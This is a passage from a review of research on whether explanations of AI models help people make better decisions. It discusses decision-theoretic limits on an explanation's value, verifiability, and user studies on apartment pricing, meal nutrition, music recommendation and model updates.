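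When people already know the right answer, as in recognising objects in photographs, they can spot a wrong output without any explanation. They don't know the answer when predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. For tasks like this, Chen and colleagues derive from the second theorem that complementary performance is impossible without assumptions about what people know. Someone who knows nothing about the task can do no better than copy every output, which gives exactly the model's accuracy.

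### What people have to know

To illustrate the theorems, Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic with a model's help. The model labels a text as sports, and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that this string of symbols goes with the sports label, which helps it predict the model's labels. But it learns nothing about what sports are, so it can't tell when a label is wrong.

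People who understand the text can use the same explanation to judge the model. They can ask whether the highlighted feature is relevant. A judge has reason to doubt a prediction of reoffending that relied on race, for example. They can also ask whether the feature pushes the output in a plausible direction. A judge who believes that education makes reoffending less likely should be suspicious of a model that predicts reoffending because the defendant is well educated.

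Readers can misjudge whether a model's reasons are relevant if their own beliefs about the task are wrong. In one set of hotel reviews, a model learned to treat the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. The word could be a real clue, because people who invent a hotel stay tend to leave out specific details such as the street or neighbourhood. But most readers would call it irrelevant, since all the hotels were in Chicago, and if they dismissed it they would reject some correct outputs. Working out why the word matters would teach them something new about fake reviews, which Chen and colleagues count as another way explanations can improve decisions.

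They also recommend including information about the model's errors in the explanation, for instance that the model is right 90% of the time when it relies on "Chicago". Someone has to compare the model's outputs with correct answers to get that figure, so the theorem no longer applies, and even the alien could use the figure.

Developers debugging a model usually know the correct answers already. They need to know why the model got particular cases wrong, and an explanation that is accurate on average may not show them. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this for circuits, which are small parts of a neural network identified as responsible for some behaviour. In one task, the language model GPT-2 small had to complete sentences by naming the person who was given something. If a sentence mentions Sara and Courtney, and Courtney is the giver, the correct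 answer is Sara.

The researchers replaced the activity outside each circuit with averages and checked whether the circuit still chose the same name as the full model. The circuits matched the model in 97.3% to 99.5% of the cases it got right, but in only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. In one test set, the model made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, so an average over all prompts would barely show the problem. Adding back some omitted parts of the network raised one circuit's agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. The gap was smaller in some other tasks, and one circuit for completing computer code reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

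### An experiment on intuitions

Chen and colleagues tested the role of people's knowledge with 242 online participants. Each participant judged whether each of eight people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on the person's age and education. A simulated model gave its answer and highlighted the feature it had supposedly relied on. For 106 of the participants, the researchers replaced the labels "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B" so that they could not use what they knew about income.

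The researchers expected people without this knowledge to follow the model more. They report that these participants agreed with it 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the real feature names. However, the first group's figures in the appendix average about 45%, which would reverse the result, so this part of the experiment is unreliable evidence.

The other part covers 70 participants who saw the real names and believed that income rises with age and education, and that education matters more. The table illustrates the four kinds of case with a person in their mid-twenties who has a master's degree. The agreement rates also include the reverse cases, where someone in their late forties had only been to middle school.

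| Model's answer | Highlighted feature | Participants who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000 | Education | 90.71% |
| Above $50,000 | Age | 83.57% |
| Below $50,000 | Age | 25.00% |
| Below $50,000 | Education | 22.14% |

The first two rows are the most informative because the model's answer is the same in both and only the highlighted feature differs. Participants agreed with the model 7 percentage points more often when the explanation matched what they believed (p = 0.017). The much larger drop in the last two rows is weak evidence about the effect of explanations, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because participants would probably have rejected those answers anyway.

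So people compare explanations with what they already believe. But the researchers measured agreement, not whether participants were right. A sensible-looking explanation would presumably increase agreement with a wrong answer too.

### The most an explanation can add

The alien knows nothing about its task, whereas *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) starts with an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the available information relates to the outcome. Its framework measures an explanation's value by how much it improves a specific decision.

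To define a decision task, a researcher lists the possible states of the world, the available actions and the payoff u(a, s) for taking action a when the state is s. The definition also includes the probability of each state together with each piece of information the person might see. The rational benchmark is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the information V:

R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) · u(a, s)

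For each piece of information v, this person works out how likely each state is and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The benchmark is the average of these payoffs. R(∅) is the corresponding payoff for someone who knows how common each state is but has no information about the individual case.

In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether a patient needs a biopsy. A biopsy has a value of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not doing one always has a value of 0.5. Half of the patients have a 0.7 risk of disease, and the other half have a 0.1 risk. The doctor can tell from a patient's scan which group the patient is in.

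A doctor who ignores the scans faces an average risk of 0.4. A biopsy for everyone pays 0.4 on average and a biopsy for no one pays 0.5, so the best option is to do none, and R(∅) = 0.5. A doctor who uses the scans does a biopsy only on high-risk patients:

R(X) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6

Now add a model that predicts disease from the scan, and an explanation E that highlights the parts of the scan behind the prediction. Guo and colleagues proved that for the ideal doctor

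R(X, g(X), E) = R(X, g(X)).

This is their Proposition 1. The proof uses the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that processing a signal further cannot make it more useful to an ideal decision-maker. The explanation is a function of the scan and the prediction, so someone who has both could in principle compute it and learns nothing new from seeing it. It can't make them worse off either, because they can ignore it. In the example, no explanation can raise the payoff above 0.6.

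A real doctor may be tired or in a hurry. One who overlooks the warning signs and never does a biopsy gets a payoff of 0.5. If highlights make this doctor notice the signs in half of the high-risk patients, the payoff rises to 0.55, and if the doctor notices them in all of these patients, it rises to 0.6. The explanation helps by making information already in the scan easier to use.

Real people know more than the alien and less than the ideal doctor, which leaves room for explanations to help. But the most they can help depends on the task, and a better explanation method cannot raise that limit. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman concludes that researchers should calculate this limit before they run an experiment. If the best use of the case information is hardly better than ignoring it, the task can't show whether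 an explanation method works.

She also warns against scoring people by a rule they were never told. A doctor who thinks missing a disease is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy might biopsy everyone. That would score only 0.4 in the example and look like a failure to use the explanation.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues use D for the decisions people make without the explanation, and B₁ and B₀ for people's actual average payoffs with and without it.

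| Value | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(∅) | The most anyone could gain by using the case information |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(D) | How much of that information people's own decisions do not yet reflect |
| Behavioural | B₁ − B₀ | How much people's results actually change |

In the biopsy example, the theoretic value is 0.1. The human-complementary value is also 0.1 for the doctor who never does a biopsy, because making the same decision for every patient gives no information about who is ill. The human-complementary value is 0 for a doctor who already does a biopsy on exactly the high-risk patients.

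R(D) measures how much information people's decisions contain, even if the decisions are bad. A confused doctor who did a biopsy on all the low-risk patients and none of the high-risk ones would get a payoff of only 0.3. But an ideal observer could reverse each of the doctor's decisions and get 0.6, so the human-complementary value would be 0. A good explanation could still raise the doctor's payoff from 0.3 to 0.6, a behavioural value of 0.3, which is three times the theoretic value. Guo and colleagues note that the behavioural value can exceed the theoretic one when people start out doing worse than someone who ignores the case information. They regard this as a sign of a badly designed task, since just telling people how common each state is could improve their results.

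The human-complementary value also divides into two parts. R(D, E) − R(D) is the information that the explanation adds to people's decisions, and R(X) − R(D, E) is the information in the case that the decisions and explanation together still miss. In a version of the biopsy example with real chest X-rays, the images contained a lot of information that the decisions did not reflect (about 0.12), but explanations from LIME, SHAP or similar past cases added little of it by themselves. The decisions came from a program that applied rules to radiologists' reports, so they only roughly approximate what doctors would decide.

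### What random heatmaps imply

Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse two experiments. In the first, from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), online participants each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with about 80 people in each condition. People alone did no better than chance, and the model was right 87% of the time. Some participants saw only the model's label. Others also saw a heatmap of the ten words that mattered most to the model, two similar reviews, or a heatmap of randomly chosen words.

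The table shows how much each addition raised accuracy compared with the label alone.

| Added to the label | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues on beer and book reviews, the gains ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to how well people could already do each task. Participants' own judgements of hotel reviews contained little information about which ones were fake, so explanations could add a lot. People can usually tell on their own whether a beer review is positive, and most of the explanations added almost no information to their decisions.

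The random heatmaps make this account less convincing, because they contained no information about the review or the model but still produced about 70% of the gain from real heatmaps. Participants could have improved simply by following the model more often. When a model is right 87% of the time, following it about 9 percentage points more often, on right and wrong labels alike, raises accuracy by 0.07.

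In Lai and Tan's study, people agreed with the model 78.7% of the time with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones, both significantly more often than with the label alone. Their accuracy with real heatmaps was 72.5%, which implies that they followed about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones. They were therefore only slightly better at recognising right labels than if they had followed labels at random.

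People agreed with the model significantly more often when they saw real heatmaps than when they saw random ones. Lai and Tan conclude that participants got some useful information from the highlighted words. But the real heatmaps may just have been more persuasive, and the confidence intervals for the two gains in accuracy overlap. Without the random heatmaps, the whole gain of 0.10 would have looked like a benefit of explaining the model. A positive behavioural value is therefore weak evidence that people learned anything, especially when the model is much better at the task than they are.

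### An audit with simulated decisions

Guo and colleagues also applied the framework to a task where an auditor must find out whether a language model was trained on toxic comments. They trained one model on such comments and another on harmless ones. The auditor saw a prompt, the model's continuation and descriptions of up to five features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns people can label.

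For an ideal auditor, the first three features provided nearly all the useful information. In the actual test, one or two features did not improve accuracy, while three, four and five improved it by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor left much of the information unused and that training might help.

The language model Qwen3-14B, rather than people, made the decisions in this test, and it had also written the descriptions of the features. It was instructed to act as a security analyst only in the trials with features, so the wording of the instructions could account for some of the difference. The example shows how to apply the framework to an audit, but not how well human auditors would use such features.

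### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that explanations make complementary performance possible only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. For a single decision, they consider verifiability much more important than faithfulness.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The model predicts that there is a way out and highlights a path. Finding a path can take a long time, but checking that the highlighted one doesn't cross a wall is quick. People can then accept the answers that pass this check and spend their effort on the rest. If the path does cross a wall, the answer may still be right, because the maze may have another way out. Fok and Weld expect no such saving of effort if the question is which of three exits is nearest and the model draws a path to only one of them, since people would still have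 to find the other two paths.

Highlighted text can sometimes help a reader check a model's answer. If a model says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. But if it labels a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader can't be sure without reading on, because the review might end by calling the film terrible. A right answer can also come with an absurd explanation, and a person who rejects the answer for that reason makes a mistake.

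Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanations allowed verification, and all five achieved complementary performance. Of the 24 tasks whose explanations did not allow verification, 21 failed to achieve complementary performance, and the other three achieved it even when people saw only the model's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the experiments' results were already known.

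Guo and colleagues reject verifiability as a requirement. They argue that an explanation can improve decisions without revealing whether the answer is right. For example, it can show that a model is unreliable, which leads people to rely more on their own knowledge. The biopsy example supports their argument, since highlights that draw attention to warning signs can raise the doctor's payoff from 0.5 to 0.6 without verifying that any patient is ill. Three in ten of the patients who get a biopsy turn out to be healthy.

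In many real decisions, such as whether to lend someone money, nobody can verify the right answer in advance. Fok and Weld point out that two applicants with identical details can turn out differently, so they prefer to judge people by whether they relied on whichever was more likely to be right, themselves or the model. They also allow for degrees of verification, and they accept that an explanation can help by exposing an obvious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on something outside the lung. But if any evidence about the answer counts as partial verification, their theory covers nearly every useful explanation and predicts very little.

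Guo and colleagues are right that an explanation can help people even if it doesn't let them verify the model's answer. But in their reanalysis, no such explanation led a person and a model to do better together than either did alone. Participants who saw heatmaps judged 72.5% of the hotel reviews correctly, compared with 87% for the model. Verifiability remains a good rule of thumb for designers who want the pair to outperform both the person and the model.

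People may also rely on an explanation instead of checking for mistakes. Rollwagen and colleagues suspected this of the hospital staff they studied, who tended to trust the system more if they found it well explained (a correlation of 0.71).

### If people lack the model's inputs

Proposition 1 assumes that the person can see everything the explanation is based on. If they can't, an explanation can give even an ideal decision-maker new information. Suppose the doctor never sees the scans, and the model flags every patient as "abnormal". Because every patient gets the same flag, the doctor can do no better than 0.5. If the explanation adds "fresh shadow" for the high-risk patients and "old scar" for the low-risk ones, a doctor who knows what these signs mean can reach 0.6. R(g(X), E) can therefore be higher than R(g(X)), but never higher than R(X), the best result possible with the scan itself.

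This case also violates the assumption behind the second theorem of Chen and colleagues, because the explanation contains useful information that the output left out. Many real outputs omit information. For example, a model may give the same label at 51% confidence as at 99%. In the beer review experiment, the model's confidence was a good guide to where it made mistakes. To use that guide, however, people have to know that low confidence goes with more errors, and they can learn this only from the model's track record.

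People may also know things that the model doesn't. Suppose that a quarter of the high-risk patients have an old injury that explains the shadow on the scan. Their true risk is 0.1, and the risk for the other three quarters is 0.9, so the average is still 0.7. A doctor who has asked about injuries can skip those biopsies:

0.5 × (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

This is better than the 0.6 that anyone could achieve from the scan alone. A highlight on the shadow could help the doctor by showing that the prediction depends on something the injury explains. Guo and colleagues allow for such private knowledge by including people's own decisions in the information used to calculate the benchmark. If this raises the benchmark, the higher figure becomes the limit.

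### If people don't know how often the model is wrong

The ideal decision-maker in Proposition 1 also knows how reliable the model is, but Lai and Tan's participants knew this only if the researchers told them. Participants who saw only the model's label were right 61.9% of the time. Adding a statement that the model was about 87% accurate raised this to 74.6%, slightly more than the heatmap did. Part of the heatmap's benefit may therefore have come from making an accurate model look competent.

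That impression would have been harmful with a less accurate model. If people follow a model's advice 9 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy stays the same when the model is right half of the time and falls by about 2 points when it is right 40% of the time. A random heatmap looks equally convincing however accurate the model is.

Telling people the error rate may not be enough, because they can misread it. In another part of Lai and Tan's study, participants followed the model more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing, although 50% is no better than a coin toss. Adding that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of this effect.

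Even a correct error rate doesn't show how the model's mistakes relate to the person's own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that to make the best use of AI advice, people need to know how reliable the AI is, how reliable their own judgement is and how much the two overlap. People who misjudge these can do worse with advice than alone. For example, if an officer and a model both judge applicants mainly by income, their agreement gives the officer little independent confirmation. An accurate list of the features the model used could help the officer notice this overlap, though it wouldn't show whether the model is right.

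The overlap between human and model errors also limits how much people and models can gain from working together. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions that these errors must meet for a person and a model together to outperform either alone. It finds that current models do not naturally meet the conditions on a range of real-world forecasting tasks. Prompts designed to make the models err on different questions from people had a limited effect.

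## Experiments that measure understanding and decisions together

Most experiments test either how well people predict a model's output or how well they decide with its help. Comparing results between the two kinds of experiment is risky because the models, tasks and participants all differ. A few studies have measured both with the same system, and their results differ on whether understanding a model helps people use it.

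### Apartment prices with visible and hidden coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments with help from a model. For some, the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight. Half of each group could see the model's coefficients, while the other half saw only its input features and predicted price.

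The two-feature model was simple enough to work out by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, whichever model they had. The researchers built the two models to agree closely and rounded their prices to the nearest $100,000, so the four groups got identical advice on nearly all the apartments. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the model was presented.

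In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and were then tested on twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. Simulation error is the gap between their guess and the model's prediction, while deviation is the gap between their estimate and that prediction, which shows how closely they followed the model.

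The first three columns of figures are averages for ten ordinary apartments. The last column is for one apartment that the model badly overpriced, at $1.5 million.

| Model as shown | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error in own estimate | Estimate for the overpriced apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible coefficients | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
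| Eight features, visible coefficients | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, hidden coefficients | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, hidden coefficients | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |

People who saw two coefficients predicted the model's output much better. Those who saw eight predicted it significantly worse than the other three groups did, so showing the coefficients helped only when there were few of them.

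Being better at predicting the model did not lead people to use it better. On the ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, and all four groups would have done better by copying its price. But the group with two visible coefficients deviated from that price about as much as the group with eight hidden ones (p = 0.5). The four groups' estimates were about equally accurate, and all were better than those of people who had no model, whose average error was $331,000.

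The overpriced apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 for an apartment of the same size with one bathroom. People who could see the coefficients stayed significantly closer to the model's price than people who could not (p = 0.003). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected people who could see the coefficients to notice that something was wrong.

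The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price to compare with the estimates. They also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which the models valued at well over $1 million. Here too, people who used a model with visible coefficients made larger errors than people who used one with hidden coefficients, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

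A second experiment with 750 new participants divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The results were much the same. Simulation error averaged $12,000 with two visible coefficients and $20,000 to $26,000 in the other groups. For the three-bathroom apartment, which the model now priced at $150,000, the groups with visible coefficients estimated $146,000 and $136,000, and those with hidden coefficients estimated $132,000 and $122,000.

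### Anchoring or too much information

The harm did not appear in the third experiment. Its 1,000 participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw any model, and then revised their estimates. This let the researchers measure the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ is the revised one and m is the model's price. A person who adopts the model's price scores 1, and one who moves halfway towards it scores 0.5. The group averages were between 0.55 and 0.64, with no significant difference between people who saw a model's two coefficients and people whose model had eight hidden ones. People who saw the coefficients were also no worse at correcting the model's price for either unusual apartment.

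Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two reasons why the earlier harm might have disappeared. One is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have already seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while looking at their guess of the model's price. For anyone who could work out the model's price, that guess was very high. People who couldn't see the coefficients guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. In the third experiment, people saw their own first estimate instead.

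The other reason is information overload. A screen full of coefficients may distract people from the apartment itself and make them overlook the three bathrooms. Participants in the third experiment had already studied every apartment without that distraction.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and dropped the step of guessing its price. Half of the participants saw a red warning beside the unusual apartments. It pointed out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked people to take it into account. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report these average estimates for two one-bedroom apartments with three bathrooms each:

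| Coefficients and warning | 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who could see the model's coefficients again corrected the model less than people who could not. With the warning, the difference was not significant for either apartment.

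These results suggest that anchoring on the guess was not the main cause. For the larger apartment, the gap between the visible-coefficient and hidden-coefficient conditions was $110,000 when no participants guessed the model's price, and $120,000 for the same model in the first experiment, when all participants did.

Overload fits the fourth experiment better, since the warning only repeated facts that were already on the screen. But the warning also included instructions for using those facts, which could have lowered people's estimates whatever the original problem was. The first experiment's results also count against overload. If too much detail stops people from noticing mistakes, those who saw eight coefficients should have done worse than those who saw two, but their average estimate for the overpriced apartment was lower ($1.38 million compared with $1.48 million). The researchers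 did not track where people looked or ask how they reasoned, so they could not observe overload directly.

A third possibility is that people who understand a simple rule start to believe it. In a small preliminary test, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's answer. Those who had already used the model with two visible coefficients gave estimates closer to the model's than the other groups did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the coefficients and were using them to price apartments. This would make their estimates more accurate for ordinary apartments but less accurate for the ones the formula gets wrong. A loan officer might likewise learn that the model approves incomes of 60 or more and come to think of 60 as the right cutoff.

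The participants were laypeople using linear models for a single kind of decision, so an experienced estate agent might react differently.

### The same explanations in two tasks

In the apartment experiments, each person did both tasks. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave the two tasks to different people. Both groups saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The AI was right 75% of the time.

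Each participant saw two kinds of explanation from the AI. Example-based explanations showed four other plates the AI treated as similar. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, which people could use to reason about the fat content.

In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, then guessed what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task, a test that stands in for the real one. In the other, 65 people saw the AI's answer and the explanation, then decided for themselves whether the meal was above the threshold.

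| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Guessing the AI's answer** | | |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% |
| Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Trusted this AI more | 35% | 65% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

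People who guessed the AI's answers preferred explanations that gave examples, while people who made decisions with the AI's help preferred explanations that listed ingredients. Yet the decision-makers followed the AI's wrong answers less often with examples (37% of the time) than with lists (52%, p = 0.01). They followed its right answers about equally often with both, so the examples made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

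The guessing test showed a tie in accuracy, so a designer who relied on it would have missed this 15-point difference. Choosing the explanation that the decision-makers said they liked would have left them more exposed to mistakes.

The reversal, however, was in people's opinions. People guessed equally accurately with both explanations, and their overall accuracy in deciding did not differ significantly either. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Because different people did the two tasks, the study cannot show whether people who are good at predicting the AI are also good at deciding with it.

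Explanations of either kind improved decisions on average. People who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the 19 people who saw only the AI's answer and 46% for the 18 who worked alone. But the AI would have been right 75% of the time by itself.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference between the tasks comes from mental effort. People have to study the explanation to guess the AI's answer, but they can make the decision by just accepting that answer. In the guessing experiment, 61% of participants said the ingredient lists took more thought. The researchers suspect that decision-makers avoided this work by trusting the AI, and perhaps found it more impressive because its explanations looked demanding.

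A small follow-up study fits this account. Eleven people made the same decisions while describing their thoughts aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples, as people in the guessing experiment had. Talking about the explanations may have forced them to pay attention, but none of the experiments measured how closely anyone read the explanations. Most of the eleven were graduate students, and with so few people the result could easily be chance.

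### Correcting a music recommender

Better mental models were associated with better results in an earlier study of a music recommender. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) asked 62 people to use an internet radio system for five days. Users started a station by naming an artist and then corrected its choices, for example by saying that a song was too mellow or telling the station to prefer garage rock.

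Half of the participants got a 15-minute introduction to the controls. The others got the same introduction plus 15 minutes on how the system worked, including how it identified similar artists and which properties of the sound it measured.

Participants then answered six questions about which action would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more music by artists similar to the Beatles. The score was

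score = Σ cᵢ · kᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer to question i and −1 for an incorrect one, and kᵢ runs from 1 to 4 depending on how many of the options the person could rule out. The score therefore ranged from −24, for someone who was always sure and always wrong, to 24. People with the longer tutorial scored significantly higher, both on the first day and on the fifth.

The participants whose scores improved most over the five days were significantly more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. This is a correlation between individuals, and the tutorial alone does not easily explain it, since neither group's average score changed significantly after the first day. People who put more effort into their stations may have both learned more about the system and ended up with better music.

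Satisfaction is a reasonable measure of success here because a radio station is meant to please its listener, though it would be a weak measure for a loan officer or a doctor.

### Learning where a system makes mistakes

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) directly studied people's knowledge of a system's errors in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They built a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects on an assembly line as defective or not. Players could accept Marvin's label or pay for a perfect check.

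The researchers chose the correct labels at random, so no player could learn to do the task. But Marvin's errors followed a pattern. For instance, it might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else. Players saw their earnings after each round, which let them work out the pattern.

A correct label that the player accepted earned 4 cents, a wrong one cost 16 cents, and a check earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who accepted every label would earn nothing on average:

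0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0

A player who checked the blue squares and accepted everything else would earn 4 cents on 80 of every 100 objects, or $3.20. The whole gain comes from knowing where Marvin makes mistakes. Bansal and colleagues found that people learned this more easily when fewer features defined the errors and when the errors always occurred under the same conditions.

An update can make this knowledge outdated. Halfway through a game of 150 objects, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For some players, the new Marvin made errors only on objects the old one had also got wrong, such as small blue squares. These players did better than they would have without an update. For others, the new Marvin made errors on objects the old one had labelled correctly. These players did worse than those who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they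 had to learn a new set of errors.

In the worst case, all the new errors fall outside the blue squares. A player who still checks only blue squares then accepts 65 right labels and 15 wrong ones in every 100, and earns

65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents,

compared with $3.20 before the update.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible to the extent that it preserves the old model's correct answers:

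compatibility = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

Researchers trained models on 200 real cases and then trained replacements on 5,000. When one type of model predicted whether borrowers would default, the replacement was better overall but got about a third of the cases wrong that its predecessor had got right (a compatibility score of 0.66). When the same type of model predicted deaths in hospital, the score was only 0.40. Many real updates would involve a smaller increase in data, so these figures may exaggerate the usual disruption.

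Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training for mistakes on cases the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate penalty made updates more compatible and reduced accuracy only slightly, while requiring very high compatibility reduced it more.

### Why understanding helped in some cases

People in the apartment experiments learned the model boundary (the pricing formula), while Marvin's players learned the model error (the blue squares). The errors are directly useful even to someone who knows nothing else. Chen and colleagues proved that knowing the boundary doesn't reveal the errors to someone who lacks independent knowledge of the right answer.

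Baer and colleagues call the ability to predict an AI's decisions a "minimal requirement", although they accept that it need not improve joint performance. Decisions like those in the Marvin game don't require this ability, because players saw Marvin's label before they chose. They could benefit from knowing Marvin's weak spots without being able to predict its labels.

But they learned those weak spots from feedback after every object, and people rarely get such feedback on real decisions. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test a system and tell users how it performs on particular groups of cases. In the loan example, developers could tell the officer that the model wrongly refuses people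 earning between 50,000 and 60,000, which the officer could not learn from the cutoff alone.

People's knowledge of the task also matters. Radio listeners know best which songs they want to hear, so once they understand how the recommender chooses, they can recognise a bad choice and correct it. The people judging meals knew little about fat content, but they could recognise food. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and someone who saw the AI's four "similar" plates could spot the mistake without knowing anything about nutrition.

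Knowledge of the task doesn't help if people don't use it. Participants in the apartment experiments presumably knew that three bathrooms are odd in a one-bedroom apartment, and they lowered their estimates when a warning reminded them. Attention may therefore explain why an accurate and readable formula did harm. Designers can redirect people's attention without changing the explanation, for example by asking people for their own estimate first.

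This account comes from comparing studies that also differ in many other ways, and none varied all three factors together. Even the effects of AI errors need more study, because *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared how different patterns of error affect people working with a system.

Recent experiments that test the same people on predicting an AI's output and on answering correctly have not settled whether better understanding leads to better decisions. In the house-price study by Röber and colleagues, explanations did not improve people's guesses of either the AI's estimate or the actual price once the AI's estimate was no longer visible, so there was no gain in understanding that could have improved decisions.

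*Keeping Parts Honest*, the bird study, scores each answer against both the model's prediction and the bird's true species. Participants who saw explanations from the paper's own method were more confident when they answered correctly (2.95 on a four-point scale) than when they did not (2.32), which could help them judge when to rely on themselves. But when the model misidentifies the bird, one answer cannot match both the model and the truth, so even a participant who understands the model perfectly and knows the bird must fail one of the two tests. The apartment experiments avoided this conflict by asking participants to estimate the model's price and the real price separately.

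## Advice designed around the decision instead of the model

A doctor who receives a model's diagnosis has to work out both whether the model's reasoning is sound and what is wrong with the patient. Most explanations address the model's reasoning. Some researchers have instead changed what advice the system shows, when it appears or how easily people can check it.

### Evidence for and against each option

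*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always gives an answer and then defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what the person is thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it. At a talk with an audience of over 100, only three people preferred Bluster. Miller argues that most decision-support systems nevertheless resemble Bluster. The paper's proposed alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option, usually without recommending one, and lets the person choose which options to examine.

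Miller's example is a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. A typical system might output "basal cell carcinoma", a type of skin cancer, and list the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as reasons. A doctor who suspects melanoma could ask why the system chose carcinoma, but would get only a further defence of carcinoma and never see the case for melanoma.

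The evaluative version highlights basal cell carcinoma, melanoma and actinic keratosis as likely categories. If the doctor selects carcinoma, it shows the same four signs as evidence for that diagnosis and three others as evidence against it: the lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour. The doctor can then look at the evidence on melanoma and combine the evidence on both with what they know about the patient.

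Miller argues that evaluative AI suits the way experts think, since they tend to form a hunch quickly and then test it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. Miller intends evaluative AI for fairly important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider.

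Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version using a statistical measure called the weight of evidence. For an observation x and a hypothesis h, it is

weight = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

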